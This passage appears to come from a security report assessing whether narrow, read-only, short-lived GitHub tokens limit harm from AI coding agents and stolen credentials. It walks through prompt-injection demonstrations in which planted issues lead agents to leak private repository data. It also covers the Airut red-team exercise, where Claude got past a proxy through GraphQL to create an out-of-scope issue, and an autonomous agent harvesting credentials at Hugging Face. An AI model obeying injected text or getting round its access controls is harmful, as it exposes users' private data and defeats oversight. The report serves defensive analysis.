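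CapScope failed to complete seven repairs, but only two of those failures came from a limit that was too narrow. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right fix but the work never passed to the agent allowed to make it. The last three had passing tests but ran out of time. Two failures in 75 from narrow limits is a much lower rate than the under-grant rate Noyan measured. The comparison favors CapScope, though, because a small project with one bug offers few chances for a wrong prediction.

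The extra time is a larger drawback. The mean time was more than double that with no limits, partly because agents kept trying after being refused. In 34 runs, the model tried to carry out the hidden instruction, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. A person supervising the session might have stopped it after the first refusal.

A session token resembles the shared policy, since everything in the sandbox can use it. But the rate of 33 successes in 75 can't be used to predict the rate for the payment agent. The repair needed permission to edit code, while the payment agent only has to explain a test, so a shared policy for its task could have forbidden every edit.

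The two mechanisms also act in different places. The hidden instructions in this experiment affected a local copy of the project, which a read-only GitHub token would not have prevented. The token would have stopped only an attempt to push changes to the shared repository. CapScope doesn't try to keep code confidential. It allowed agents to read the project by default, and a permitted test command could run malicious code from a package. An operator could sensibly use both, together with network limits on the sandbox.

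### What a direct test would measure

The experiments by Noyan, by Sharma and colleagues, and by Bouras and colleagues support the idea that limits fitted to a task can remove a lot of unneeded access, and that software outside the model can enforce those limits against injected instructions. None of them gave a coding agent a read-only token for one repository and then attacked it, and they don't measure how much a session token reduces the harm from an attack or how often a service would choose the wrong repository.

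A score like Noyan's would make the session token look almost perfect. If reading a repository has a weight of 1 and writing has a weight of 3, as in elastic least privilege, an organisation-wide token that can read and write 400 repositories has a weight of 400 × 4 = 1,600. The session token has a weight of 1, so narrowing removes 99.94% of the weight. A token for the wrong repository would get the same score, as would a token for a repository whose history contains a working password to the production database.

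Surapani and colleagues list nine things that a benchmark for authorisation should measure. One is the rate of false denials on legitimate tasks, which they say studies almost always omit, although Noyan, Sharma and Bouras all measured some version of it. Another is whether the system withstands attackers who adapt to it. Noyan used no attacks, while Sharma and Bouras used fixed ones. The list also includes delay, the completeness of the audit record, the rejection of out-of-date rights, and whether the system detects what an agent can infer by combining permitted information. The review found no mechanism that more than partly limits what an agent accumulates in this way, and a session token does no better.

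Researchers could test this directly by running the same agent on the same tasks with an organisation-wide token and with a session token. They would plant instructions and working credentials in the repositories, then let attackers revise the instructions after each failure. For each token, the researchers would record how many repositories the attackers read or changed, how many credentials the attackers used and how much code left the sandbox.

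The tasks would have to include difficult cases, such as running a test that depends on a library in another repository, to measure how often the narrow token blocks legitimate work. They should also include the contractor's question about payroll, because the review's list covers confused deputies.

The researchers should also record what happens after a refusal. If developers or agents often respond by finding a broader credential, the session token would give less protection in practice than its limits imply.

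## What security researchers' demonstrations show

Security researchers attack products that people use, so they run into default settings and forgotten components that invented tasks leave out. In four demonstrations published in 2025 and 2026, a researcher or an agent accessed or wrote to code on GitHub in a way the owner hadn't intended. Of the four systems, only Airut used a narrowed installation token. For the other three, the steps of the attack indicate what limiting access to one repository, to reading or to one hour would have changed.

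### A planted issue and GitHub's MCP server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An agent connected to GitHub's MCP server can read files and issues or open pull requests, with the permissions of the user's credential. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how a stranger could use that connection to obtain the user's private data.

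The researchers set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories about personal matters. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue in a public repository, so they opened one containing injected instructions. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop app, to look at the game's open issues.

The agent read the planted issue, followed its instructions to look in the private repositories, and put what it found in a pull request on the game's public repository. The pull request named a private project and disclosed the owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

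Nobody stole a token, and the user had permission to make every call. Invariant Labs says the server's code has no flaw, so GitHub can't solve the problem by patching the server. As with Hardy's compiler, a program used one party's authority on behalf of another.

By default, Anthropic's app asks the user to confirm each tool call, which gave the owner a chance to stop the attack. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects people only if they check the details of every action, which becomes a burden when an agent takes many actions.

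Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. Its example rule blocks any tool call that names a different repository from the one named in earlier calls. In the demonstration, the agent could still have read the game's issues, but the rule would have blocked its first attempt to open a private repository.

A session token for the game's repository would have stopped the attack at the same point, because GitHub would have refused the request. Invariant Labs prefers its own product, Guardrails, because it considers token permissions too rigid for agents. That objection is reasonable for a desktop assistant whose user switches between jobs without naming a repository in advance. Unlike the token, though, the rule lets the agent's first call determine the repository, so if the injected text were on a web page, the agent could go straight to a private repository and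 the rule would allow it. The rule also covers only the tools that somebody has listed.

With a read-only token for all the repositories, the agent would still have read the private files, but GitHub would have refused the pull request. By then the owner's salary would have been in the model's context, and the agent could have sent it through another channel, such as a web request. A one-hour expiry would have made no difference, because the whole attack took place while the agent answered a single request.

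In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination behind this attack a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Limiting the agent to the game's repository removes its access to private data. For the failing payment test, an agent limited to one repository still has that access, because the repository it needs is private.

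GitHub has since added two partial defences to the MCP server. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would check tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys. That could stop an agent from publishing a database password, but it would probably miss a salary, which doesn't look like a credential. In December, GitHub (2025) described an optional "lockdown mode", which hides issues and pull requests in public repositories unless the author has permission to push code there.

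Lockdown mode would have stopped the attack at the start by hiding the planted issue from the agent. It would also hide every legitimate bug report from outsiders, a serious drawback for a public project. When a user proposed a similar filter in 2025, DevClass called it "interesting but crude".

The same kind of attack works on other products. Noma Security used instructions hidden in public issues to make an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows post private data in public comments, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

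### A browser editor with a token for everything

The github.dev website runs a version of Microsoft's VS Code editor in the browser. A user viewing a repository on GitHub can open it in the editor by changing github.com to github.dev in the address. The arrangement is much like an AI agent's session, although no agent is involved. Someone opens one repository to do one job, and GitHub gives the software a token.

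On June 2, 2026, Askar published a working demonstration that stole a GitHub token from anyone who followed a link. *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug* explains that GitHub doesn't limit the token to the open repository, so it can read and change every repository the user can.

The github.dev editor displays some content in an isolated frame so that a script in a file can't control the editor. But it passed key presses from the frame to the main window to keep keyboard shortcuts working, and it treated a script's key presses like a person's. A prepared file could use this to install an extension that could read the token. Askar's extension then listed the victim's private repositories. One click was enough if the victim had used github.dev before, but a first-time visitor would see a sign-in message.

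The link opened a repository that belonged to Askar, who was playing the attacker. If GitHub had limited the token to that repository, stealing it would have given him access only to a repository he already owned. Of the four cases, this one is the strongest argument for limiting a token to one repository.

Askar warns people who try the demonstration to uninstall the extension, because otherwise it stays active on every github.dev page they open. A malicious extension could therefore have got around the limit by collecting a new narrow token each time the victim opened another repository. An agent service can prevent this by starting each session in a clean sandbox, so that nothing installed in one session remains in the next.

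A read-only token would have stopped the thief from changing the victim's repositories, but not from copying the private code. It would also have stopped users from saving their own edits, a serious drawback in an editor. A one-hour expiry wouldn't have helped in this demonstration, because the extension used the token immediately.

Microsoft released two fixes on June 3. The first asks users to confirm before the browser editor opens a notebook, the type of file Askar used, and stops commands from skipping the check on an extension's publisher. The second stops notebooks from passing key presses to the editor. The Next Web's *One click on GitHub.dev is all it takes* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying it had mitigated the issue.

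Neither fix narrows the token's access, so another flaw of this kind could expose just as many repositories. Askar had already described this broad access in an advisory about a separate VS Code bug, which he reported to Microsoft in April 2023. He pointed out that code running in github.dev could steal a "fairly generous" token and use it to read and change all the user's repositories.

### CodeRabbit and the key behind the tokens

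CodeRabbit is an AI code review service. When a customer opens a pull request, it analyses the changes and posts comments on GitHub. It also runs dozens of conventional checking tools on the submitted code, and a researcher at Kudelski Security gained access to CodeRabbit's production server through one of them.

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes an attack that Kudelski Security reported to CodeRabbit on January 24, 2025 and published that August. Amiet signed up for a free trial and submitted a pull request in his own private repository. One of the checking tools could load extra code from the repository it was checking, and CodeRabbit ran that tool outside its sandbox. Amiet's code ran on CodeRabbit's server and sent back the server's environment variables.

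The variables included the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub App, a database password, and keys for several AI services. The AI reviewer correctly warned of a critical security risk in a comment on the pull request, while another part of the same service ran the risky code.

The title of Amiet's article refers to write access to a million repositories. CodeRabbit's website gave that figure as the number of repositories in review, and Amiet notes that it probably includes some on GitLab and other platforms. The number of GitHub installations, which was over 80,000 when he wrote, is more reliable. If each installation covered at least one repository, the key gave access to at least 80,000. The total may have been much higher, because customers who chose "All repositories" gave the app access to projects it never reviewed.

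Amiet tried the key on only a couple of installations, to avoid disrupting the service. He could also use it to list CodeRabbit's own private repositories, because the company runs its product on its own code. He showed what the key could do, but he didn't open a million repositories or count how many it could open.

The app could read and write code on every installation. An attacker could have copied private projects or replaced a program's official download with malware. The ten-minute lifetime Amiet gives for the resulting tokens is actually GitHub's limit for the signed JWT.

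Narrow session tokens wouldn't have stopped any of this, because a thief with the key could have requested broader ones. Replacing the key ends the access, and CodeRabbit says in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it replaced all the relevant credentials within three hours of the report.

Limits on the installation still apply to someone who has the key. CodeRabbit's app didn't have permission to edit workflow files, which define a repository's automated jobs, so Amiet couldn't have used the key to change them directly.

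CodeRabbit first turned off the tool and then moved it into the sandbox within twelve hours. It checked its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that block deployments outside it. Amiet goes further, recommending that a service that runs dozens of outside tools assume any of them may run an attacker's code. The service should isolate the tools, give them no environment variables and restrict their network connections. A sign-only vault would also have kept Amiet's code from copying the key.

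CodeRabbit's mistake was running one tool in the wrong place, and other companies make similar mistakes. In *How We Exploited Qodo*, Amiet (2026) reports running code on the production server of another code-review service's GitHub App. This could also have given an attacker write access to customers' repositories.

### Airut and the public-repository gap

Airut is an open-source system that lets people give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. It runs each conversation in an isolated container on the operator's machines. Its developer, Pyry Haulos, had already taken most of the precautions a careful operator would take. A proxy kept the real credentials out of the container and allowed connections to only a few destinations. It also checked that requests made through REST, one of GitHub's two interfaces, were for permitted repositories. The GitHub token was an installation token limited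 to two repositories.

Haulos also had Claude attack the sandbox every night to look for weaknesses. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* recounts that after several rounds, Claude created an issue in a third repository, which contained the project's public website. The proxy would have blocked the request on the REST interface, so Claude sent it through the GraphQL interface, which the proxy didn't check.

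Claude's explanation was that the GitHub App was installed across the whole organisation, but Haulos found that this was wrong, because the token covered only two repositories. He attributes the problem to GitHub letting any authenticated user, including an app, create issues in any public repository. An agent that had read private code could therefore make it public by including it in such an issue.

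Narrowing the token limited which private code the agent could read but didn't close this outbound channel. Narrowing it from two repositories to one wouldn't have closed it either. Expiry wouldn't have helped, since creating an issue takes only a moment.

It is less clear whether a read-only token would have stopped Claude. GitHub says any user who can read a repository can create an issue in it, but a fine-grained token needs write permission for issues. It also says requests made with an installation token depend only on the app's permissions. Apps acting for a user automatically get access to public resources, which GitHub (2023) extended to GraphQL, but GitHub describes this as read access. Going by this documentation, a token that can only read the payment code can't create an issue anywhere.

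Users on GitHub's community forum report that tokens with read-only permission for issues can still create them. In the thread *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, the first user describes creating an issue with such a personal access token in one of their organisation's public repositories, then deleting the issue. Another user found the same behaviour while testing installation tokens. GitHub's only reply in the thread is an automatic message thanking the first user for the feedback.

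Forum posts are fairly weak evidence, but these match what happened at Airut, and an operator can check them in a minute by trying to create an issue with a read-only token. For GraphQL, GitHub tells developers to test which permissions their requests need.

The accounts differ on how far the gap extends. The user who tested installation tokens says that a token needs some access to the repository, while Haulos says any public repository will do. Claude's test doesn't settle whether the token would have worked on a stranger's repository, because Airut's website repository, though outside the token's scope, belonged to the same organisation. The question matters to a company with no public repositories of its own, because if a company has one, the attacker can collect the data there.

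The payment agent's token would probably have the same gap. Even with a token meant only for reading and a sandbox that can connect only to GitHub, a misled agent could copy the payment code into an issue in the company's public documentation repository. GitHub's documentation implies that a read-only token can't be used to publish code this way, so an operator who relies on that documentation may not guard against it.

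Blocking GraphQL would have closed the route that Claude used. Anthropic's proxy blocks it, but Haulos rejected the idea because GitHub's command-line tool uses GraphQL for routine work such as listing pull requests. Instead, version 0.24.0 of Airut inspects each GraphQL request and rejects any that concerns a repository outside the token's scope. The operator can also list which operations to allow, and leaving issue creation off the list prevents the agent from creating issues even in its own repositories.

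Haulos doesn't think this solves the larger problem. GitHub designed its rules for people, who can normally take part in any public project, so an agent could leave stolen data in any public repository. An agent that can push code may also be able to influence GitHub's automated jobs, which can have unrestricted network access and their own secrets. A read-only token avoids this second risk. He considers personal access tokens worse, partly because an agent could use one to create a new public repository.

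He also acknowledges that each check his fix has Airut make for GitHub adds code to the proxy, which increases the chance of a bug that an attacker could exploit. He expects most operators to accept some of the risk, and he thinks that may be sensible, since public issues are probably not the biggest security gap in most systems.

### Four successes are not a rate

The demonstrations show that these attacks were possible, but they don't measure how often attackers try them or succeed. The researchers chose the targets, and in three cases they also controlled the victim's account or the system under attack. In the Airut case nobody misled the agent, because Haulos had asked it to look for a way out. Researchers rarely publish attacks that fail, so four successes don't mean that most attempts would work.

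The companies' accounts add little about how often such attacks happen. CodeRabbit says its investigation found no evidence of malicious activity or access to customer data. Askar gave a contact at GitHub only about an hour's notice, so other people had time to copy the method before Microsoft released its fixes. The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process* reports that Microsoft hadn't answered a question about how many github.dev users were exposed.

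A company that runs 300 sessions an hour around the clock runs 7,200 a day. If an attack like the one on the MCP server succeeded in one session out of 100,000, the company would lose data about every two weeks. At one in 100 million, it would lose data about once every 38 years. Invariant Labs' demonstration is consistent with either rate.

For CodeRabbit, the table refers to limits on session tokens, not on the installation.

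| Case | Would one repository have stopped it? | Would reading only have stopped it? | Would a one-hour expiry have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Yes, if the token covered only the public repository | In part: GitHub would have refused the pull request, after the agent had read the private data | No |
| github.dev | Yes for the first theft, but an extension left in place could have collected later tokens | In part: no changes, but the thief could still have copied private code | No, the extension used the token at once |
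| CodeRabbit | No, the stolen key could obtain tokens for other repositories | No, the key could obtain tokens with write access | No, the key could obtain new tokens until CodeRabbit replaced it |
| Airut | No, the agent wrote to a public repository outside the token's scope | Yes according to GitHub's documentation, no according to users' tests | No |

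## Tokens in use and tokens stolen

Researchers choose which systems to attack, so their demonstrations show little about what access companies' tokens usually grant or what thieves do with stolen tokens. Surveys and theft reports offer some evidence on both. Most of it comes from security companies, which sell products to address the problems they report.

### Access that outlasts the work

BlueFlag Security sells security software for development teams. For its *State of Developer Risk 2026*, it measured what developers, automated tools and AI coding agents were allowed to do at a number of organisations. Pogorelec (2026), in *99% of repository access tokens never expire*, gives these results:

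| What BlueFlag measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Repository tokens with no expiry date | 99% |
| Repository tokens that allow code changes | 84% |
| Repository tokens unused for more than 90 days but still valid | 47% |
| Permissions the average developer hadn't used | 61% |
| Accounts used by agents that had administrator permissions | 68% |
| Organisations with AI activity where agents used tokens that could copy every repository | About 60% |

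The figure on copying every repository matters most here because session tokens are meant to replace tokens with that much access. It suggests that broad tokens are common among the organisations BlueFlag measured. But it counts organisations, not sessions, so a company that gave one agent a broad token and a thousand others narrow ones would presumably still be in the 60%.

Many coding assistants work under the developer's own account and inherit its permissions. An assistant explaining the payment test can therefore also use permissions that the developer never uses. The developer may still need some of them, since an engineer who can restore a deleted project might go years without having to, but the assistant doesn't need them to explain a test.

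BlueFlag also found unapproved agents at 83% of the organisations. A company can't narrow the access of an agent it doesn't know about.

These organisations aren't a random sample. Companies that let a security firm examine their accounts may be more careful than average, or may have called it in because they were worried. BlueFlag also pooled its data, so a company with thousands of tokens could affect the 99% figure far more than a company with ten.

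A count of existing tokens also makes short-lived ones look rarer than they are. Suppose a company starts three agent sessions an hour and its developers have 297 old tokens that never expire. About three session tokens are valid at any moment, so 99% of the company's valid tokens never expire. Yet the company issues 26,280 session tokens a year. BlueFlag's figure measures which tokens exist at a given time, not how often companies issue short-lived ones. The tokens that exist at a given time are roughly what a thief would find.

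### Passwords that agents saved

Agents can also add credentials to the code that other agents later read. Claude Code normally asks before it runs most commands. If the user chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it may save the exact command, including any password in it, in a settings file inside the project. Claude Code tells Git on that user's computer to ignore the file, but this has no effect if the file is already in the repository.

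Apiiro, another company that sells security software, searched public GitHub repositories for these files. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies, of which 1,122 contained a total of 1,379 different secrets. Apiiro found another 1,160 secrets in Git history, shared settings files and saved conversations with agents, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026). That makes 2,539 secrets in 1,994 public repositories.

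Many of the secrets would give access to something other than the repository they were in. The 1,379 secrets in current files included 379 database passwords, 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys to Amazon's cloud. Another 42 were tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages.

Apiiro also found 734 secrets that appeared only in older versions of the file, which a session token can read too. With the 1,379 in current copies, the total is 2,113, so checking only current copies would miss about a third of them.

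In 539 of the 1,105 repositories Apiiro traced, a commit (a recorded set of changes) listing Claude as a co-author had changed the settings file. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits the file itself. An agent with a read-only token couldn't push such a commit to GitHub, although a developer might still do so later.

Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, though one company it notified confirmed that its key had been live. Apiiro counted a value as a secret only if it matched a known key format or appeared beside a public server's address, and an AI reviewer also had to agree. This method probably misses passwords for companies' internal systems, which private code may well contain.

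About 1.1% of the copies held a secret, but that rate covers only one type of file in public repositories, so it can't be used as the missing rate in the earlier calculation of secrets per private repository. Apiiro's count does show that developers and agents put credentials in repositories, and that many of these credentials would give access to databases and servers if they still worked.

### Gheist and the secrets outside the code

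On September 15, 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, began tracking a campaign that used stolen GitHub tokens automatically and in bulk. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that they recovered more than 13,500 branches the thieves had planted, from more than 850 compromised accounts. The affected repositories ranged from personal projects to companies' private code.

The thieves wanted secrets that companies store for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs. For example, a job might need a cloud password to deploy a new version of a website. GitHub stores these secrets separately from the repository's files, so copying the code doesn't reveal them, but someone who can add a workflow file can make GitHub run a job that reads them.

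The thieves' tool added such a workflow to every repository a token could reach. The job printed the secrets in its log, and the tool then downloaded the log and deleted the record of the run. The job could read the stored secrets without any permissions on its built-in token, so the workflow requested none.

| Step | Did it need write access? | Would it have failed with an expired token? |
|---|---|---|
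| Find the repositories | No | Yes |
| Copy private code | No | Yes |
| Add a branch with a new workflow | Yes | Yes |
| Download the log | No, but it needed permission to read Actions records | Yes |
| Delete the record of the run | Yes | Yes |
| Use stolen cloud credentials | No, this step didn't use GitHub | No |

With the payment agent's session token, the thieves could have copied the payment code, but GitHub would have refused the new branch. The read-only limit would therefore have protected the stored secrets as well as the code's integrity. According to SC Media's *GitHub tokens used to breach cloud environments*, Wiz found that 73% of organisations keep cloud credentials in GitHub Actions secrets.

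Read-only access might still have allowed some of the later damage. At some companies, the thieves copied private repositories before adding workflows, and hours later somebody used those companies' cloud credentials to list the contents of Amazon's store of secrets. Zorz (2026), in *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, notes that Wiz doesn't say how those credentials were obtained. If they were in the copied code, a read-only token could have exposed them too.

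The number of repositories each token could reach also mattered. Wiz found an average of about 16 planted branches per account, though some repositories may have had more than one. If a token had been limited to one repository, the tool could have used it to plant workflows only there.

McCarthy and Ramati traced some of the stolen tokens to infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords and keys from people's computers, and others to earlier attacks on widely used software, including the Trivy security scanner in March. Tokens exposed in March were about six months old when Wiz began tracking Gheist. Session tokens would have expired the day they were exposed.

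Several groups of criminals also used the accounts. On October 6, somebody used 391 compromised accounts to rename about 1,461 repositories after pirated software, to lure people into downloading malware. Of those accounts, 225 also appeared in Gheist. Twelve days later, 25 Gheist accounts created repositories to try to get free computing from GitHub. A token that expires after an hour leaves a thief little time to sell it or pass it on.

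The 13,500 branches were attempts, and many failed. Since July 28, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Every public Gheist run that Wiz checked was still waiting for approval. GitHub doesn't apply the hold to private repositories or to GitHub Enterprise Server, and the thieves' workflows did run there.

### Other campaigns with stolen GitHub tokens

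A larger campaign began on November 10. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* describes an attacker who first opened a harmless-looking pull request in each repository a stolen token could write to. The attacker then pushed code that stole Actions secrets, but only where the token's permissions and the repository's setup would let the code run.

Aikido, a security company, counted 4,837 compromised accounts, 61,764 repositories that received the first pull request, and at least 1,835 repositories (about 3%) where the stealing code ran (Bailey, 2026, *wfx-loot*). Many of the other 97% may not have had a suitable automated job, so these counts don't show that narrow permissions protected them.

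Some of the stolen tokens belonged to a GitHub App. StepSecurity found that the attacker had made 173 of the first pull requests, from 19 accounts, through the app of Fly.io, a cloud hosting company. GitHub issues the app's tokens so that it can act for users who connect their accounts. StepSecurity doesn't know how the attacker obtained the tokens and has no evidence of a break-in at Fly.io. The app has permission to write code, so its tokens gave the attacker all the access the attack needed. Using a GitHub App instead of a personal access token gives a company little protection if the app's tokens still carry broad write access.

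The GhostAction campaign of September 2025 also required write access, because the attackers again added a workflow that sent secrets out. According to Wiz's summary, it affected 327 users, 817 repositories and 3,325 secrets.

According to Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks*, attackers with stolen personal access tokens used to search code for secrets. More recently, Wiz has seen them exploit the trust between repositories and cloud accounts, using tokens with only standard developer permissions. If this shift continues, a read-only limit will become more useful, because it blocks workflow attacks but doesn't stop attackers from searching code.

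Other thieves only want to copy the code. In a campaign in May and June 2026, an attacker used stolen personal access tokens to survey the repositories of several organisations, tested the access with a few requests, and then automatically copied large amounts of private source code. CraftedSignal's *Coordinated Campaign Exploiting Compromised GitHub Personal Access Tokens* (2026) attributes the findings to Wiz. Making the tokens read-only would have stopped none of this, but if each token had been limited to one repository, the attacker could have copied only that repository with it.

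Repository copying with a stolen token can be hard to notice. Datadog Security Labs describes automated requests made with compromised tokens and old GitHub accounts. Most of the requests were for public data and looked like normal traffic, but in some cases the attackers also seem to have copied private repositories.

### What one connected service exposed

The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show what can happen when one vendor holds lasting access to many companies' data, although they involved customer records rather than code. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Companies connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections.

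From at least August 8 to August 18, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

Shorter-lived access tokens would have made little difference, because the thieves had also taken the refresh tokens used to replace them.

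Drift also connected to services other than Salesforce. According to Wiz, the thieves used stolen tokens on August 9 to open a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Wiz advised companies to treat any token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. Field Effect, a security company, says Salesloft confirmed the breach on August 19 and revoked all the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, twelve days after the first known theft.

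Google believed the thieves were mainly looking for credentials, according to ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data*. Customer records, like the support tickets at GitHub, can contain passwords for other systems, so even a read-only connection to the records can expose those systems too.

A vendor whose coding agent is installed at 700 companies is in much the same position as Salesloft. If each agent's sandbox has a session token, a thief who breaks into the sandboxes can reach only the repositories in use at that moment, and each token works for an hour at most. The narrow tokens wouldn't help if the thief got the app's private key, as Amiet did at CodeRabbit.

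In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had harvested credentials from one part of its infrastructure and used them to move into several internal clusters (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

### From five minutes to six months

A one-hour expiry helps only if a thief takes more than an hour to use the token. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) recounts a faster attack, which Microsoft disclosed in early November. In five minutes, an attacker's AI agent searched public GitHub repositories, found a leaked secret, used it to sign in to a company's cloud account and began taking data from its store of keys. The article also cites an FBI alert about similar attacks, some of which went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. GitGuardian sponsored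 the article, and one of its employees wrote it to argue for replacing credentials automatically.

But Microsoft's five minutes began when the agent started searching, not when the secret leaked. The secret could have been public for an hour or a year. Other cases measure different intervals again:

| Case | Interval | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's case | From the start of the search to the first data taken | 5 minutes |
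| FBI alert | From first targeting to privileged access, in some attacks | Under 3 hours |
| Salesloft Drift | From the first known theft of data to revocation of the Salesforce connections | 12 days |
| Apiiro's settings files | How long the file had been public, in half of the affected repositories | At least 217 days |
| Gheist | From the Trivy attack to the start of Wiz's tracking | About 6 months |

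Thieves who search for leaked credentials often have plenty of time to find them. If a one-hour session token sat in a public settings file for 217 days (5,208 hours), someone who found it at a random moment in that period would have a 1 in 5,208 chance that it still worked. An attacker who watches for new files would have much better odds, and Microsoft's case suggests that an AI agent could then use the token well within the hour.

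A malicious package inside the agent's sandbox doesn't have to search at all, so it can use the token at once.

### Why these reports can't give a rate

To estimate how often thieves abuse tokens, a researcher would need to know how many tokens of each kind were in use, how many of those were stolen, and how many of the stolen tokens the thieves managed to use. The reports cover only part of that last group, and they count it in different ways. Wiz counted branches and accounts, Aikido counted repositories, and Google counted organisations that might have been affected. Because the units differ, the sum of these counts would have no clear meaning.

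Many successful thefts probably go unnoticed. In Gheist and the November campaign, the attackers deleted the record of the automated job, and in November they also reversed their changes to the code, usually within a minute. A company that checked only its current code would find nothing wrong after such a reversal, or after a theft in which the attackers only read the code.

Incident reports also omit stolen tokens that expired before the thief tried them. If someone steals a session token on Monday and tries it on Tuesday, GitHub refuses the request. The company loses nothing and may never know about the theft, so nobody writes a report. Suppose thieves steal 1,000 session tokens and 1,000 permanent ones and try them all a day later. The permanent tokens could produce up to 1,000 incidents, while the session tokens would produce none, and the incident reports wouldn't show how many attacks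 expiry had stopped.

A lack of reported thefts involving session tokens could also just mean that few companies use them. If 99% of the tokens available to thieves never expire, as in BlueFlag's data, those who steal at random will get permanent tokens about 99% of the time, whether or not expiry protects the rest. Victims might also not notice the rare theft of a session token, even if the thief used it within minutes.
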